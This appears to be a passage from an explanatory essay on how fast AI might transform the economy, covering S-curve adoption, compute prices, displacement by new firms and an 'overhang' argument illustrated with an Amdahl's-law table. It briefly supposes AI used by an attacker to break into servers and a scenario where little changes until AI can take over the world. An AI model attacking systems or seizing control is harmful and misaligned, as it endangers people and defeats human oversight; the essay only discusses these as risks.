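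Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied, "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." The firm's *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining customers gain less from them. The share of Americans who used AI daily at work looked stable, and job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier.

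An S-curve reasonably describes the adoption of many technologies, but it can be fast or slow. On the standard (logistic) version, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ *k* years, where *k* is the annual rate at which adoption grows at the start. That is 22 years if *k* is 20% and under three years if it is 160%. Only the faster path would feel like a takeoff, though both flatten at the end.

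Citadel Securities also predicts that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing power until people became cheaper for some tasks. Suppose a person charges $50 for a task and an AI uses $5 of computing power. If the price of computing rises twelvefold, the AI costs $60 and the firm keeps the person. But if a better model needs only a tenth as much computing, the cost falls to $6. Expensive computing would limit automation even if every manager were eager to adopt AI, so this argument supports a slow economic takeoff but not the claim that slow adoption causes it.

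### New firms and AI that does not advise

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, accepts most of what Citadel Securities said about slow institutions but questions what follows from it. AI can spread through an industry without old firms changing if new firms can take their customers. Surveys of workers might miss this. Suppose that established firms in an industry employ 1,000 people who rarely use AI, and that a new firm with 20 people who rely on it heavily wins 30% of sales. Only about 2% of the industry's workers then depend on AI, but they serve 30% of the market.

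Displacement depends on a large performance gap and customers who can switch. The same post mentions that very productive and much less productive firms already coexist within industries, as they did in weaving near Mumbai. A firm that is 20% better may take decades to drive out its rivals, while one that charges a tenth of the price could do it in a few years.

In much of the economy, customers cannot easily switch providers. Nobody can start a rival court or tax office, and a new hospital needs buildings, licences and contracts with insurers. These are largely the sectors Cowen expects to be slow. New firms could most plausibly displace existing ones in software, media and professional services, where a small firm can serve customers anywhere. If those customers still need a lot of care, schooling and housing, the cost disease will limit the gain to the whole economy.

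AI can also have large effects without giving anyone advice. A company that lets AI agents write and sell software needs customers to buy the product, but those customers don't have to reorganize their work or accept a recommendation. An attacker who uses AI to break into a server doesn't need the owner's cooperation. The argument that human organizations slow everything down is therefore stronger for AI advisors than for AI in general. It is strongest where the law requires a person to decide, or where the work has to happen in a building that somebody else controls.

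These objections weaken the case for a slow economic takeoff but don't defeat it. They suggest that some industries will transform within a few years while others hold back overall economic growth.

### Whether delay makes the change sharper

Slow adoption might also make an eventual takeoff more sudden. According to the *overhang argument*, AI keeps improving while organizations are slow to adopt it, so unused capability builds up. When something removes the human step, organizations gain access to all of that capability at once.

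Amdahl's law shows how this could work. Suppose people account for 10% of a process's original time and AI does the rest. At some point the organization lets AI do the human part too, at the same speed as the rest.

| Speed of the AI | Process with the human step | Process without it | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 10 | 1.9 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 100 | 11 times |
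| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 1,000 | 101 times |

If an organization removes the human step early, it changes little at first and then speeds up as the AI does. If it waits, it gains almost nothing from later improvements in the AI until it removes the step, and then it changes all at once.

Some readers came to this idea through the economist Eli Dourado's argument for doubting that AI would soon transform the economy. He argued that the main obstacles in housing, energy, transportation and health care are rules and politics, which better technology does not remove. For example, he cited a report that the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and blamed most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

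One reader who accepted this concluded that if ordinary obstacles block the economic effects of AI, the economy may hardly change until AI is capable of taking over the world. If so, the world might get much less warning than under an influential prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. In the reader's scenario, the world might skip that four-year doubling.

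A second reader objected that Dourado's argument is about the economy and does not address how fast AI's capabilities improve. Capabilities could rise gradually while output barely moved. The first reader largely agreed, but still expected AI's *impact* to come more suddenly. This version of the overhang argument is more plausible because it assumes only a gap between what AI can do and what people let it do.

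A third reader doubted that the obstacles would last. If AI let a country grow by 20% or 30% a year, countries with restrictive rules would see others pulling ahead and relax those rules. Organizations could face similar pressure to drop human approval. If obstacles weaken as the potential gain grows, the unused capability would come into use earlier and in smaller amounts, although many countries might relax their rules at about the same time.

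Removing human steps one at a time still speeds up the process unevenly. Suppose the 10% of the process still done by people consists of ten equal steps, the AI is 100 times faster than people, and it takes over one step a year. Removing the first step raises the speed of the process from 9.2 to 10.1 times the original, while removing the last raises it from 50 to 100 times. Under a policy of gradual handover, the change could therefore look safely slow for most of a decade and then accelerate abruptly at the end.

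People can quickly start using an unused capability, as they did with ChatGPT's "thinking" models once they no longer had to select them from a menu. Factory electrification is a better comparison for a hospital, because most of its benefit came only after new buildings were built. Where work depends on equipment, training and trust, the next slow step will still limit progress after one approval is removed, so the jump will be smaller than the table suggests.

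The overhang argument also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has to learn from use. If they are right about some kind of work, AI will not become very good at that work until people use it, so little unused capability will accumulate. A large overhang is possible only where AI can learn without wide adoption, so the danger is greatest for skills that developers can improve privately, such as programming and AI research. Both sides of the joint essay agree that a rapid rise in capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

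Researchers could test the argument on a smaller scale by finding organizations that removed the same human step in different years, such as a second signature on insurance claims, and measuring how much faster each then handled its cases. If unused capability accumulates, the organizations that removed the step later, when AI was better, should show larger and more sudden gains. If the gains are similar, or take years to appear regardless of when the step was removed, other bottlenecks matter more. The researchers would also have to count the errors that got through, because paying a claim quickly but wrongly is not an improvement.
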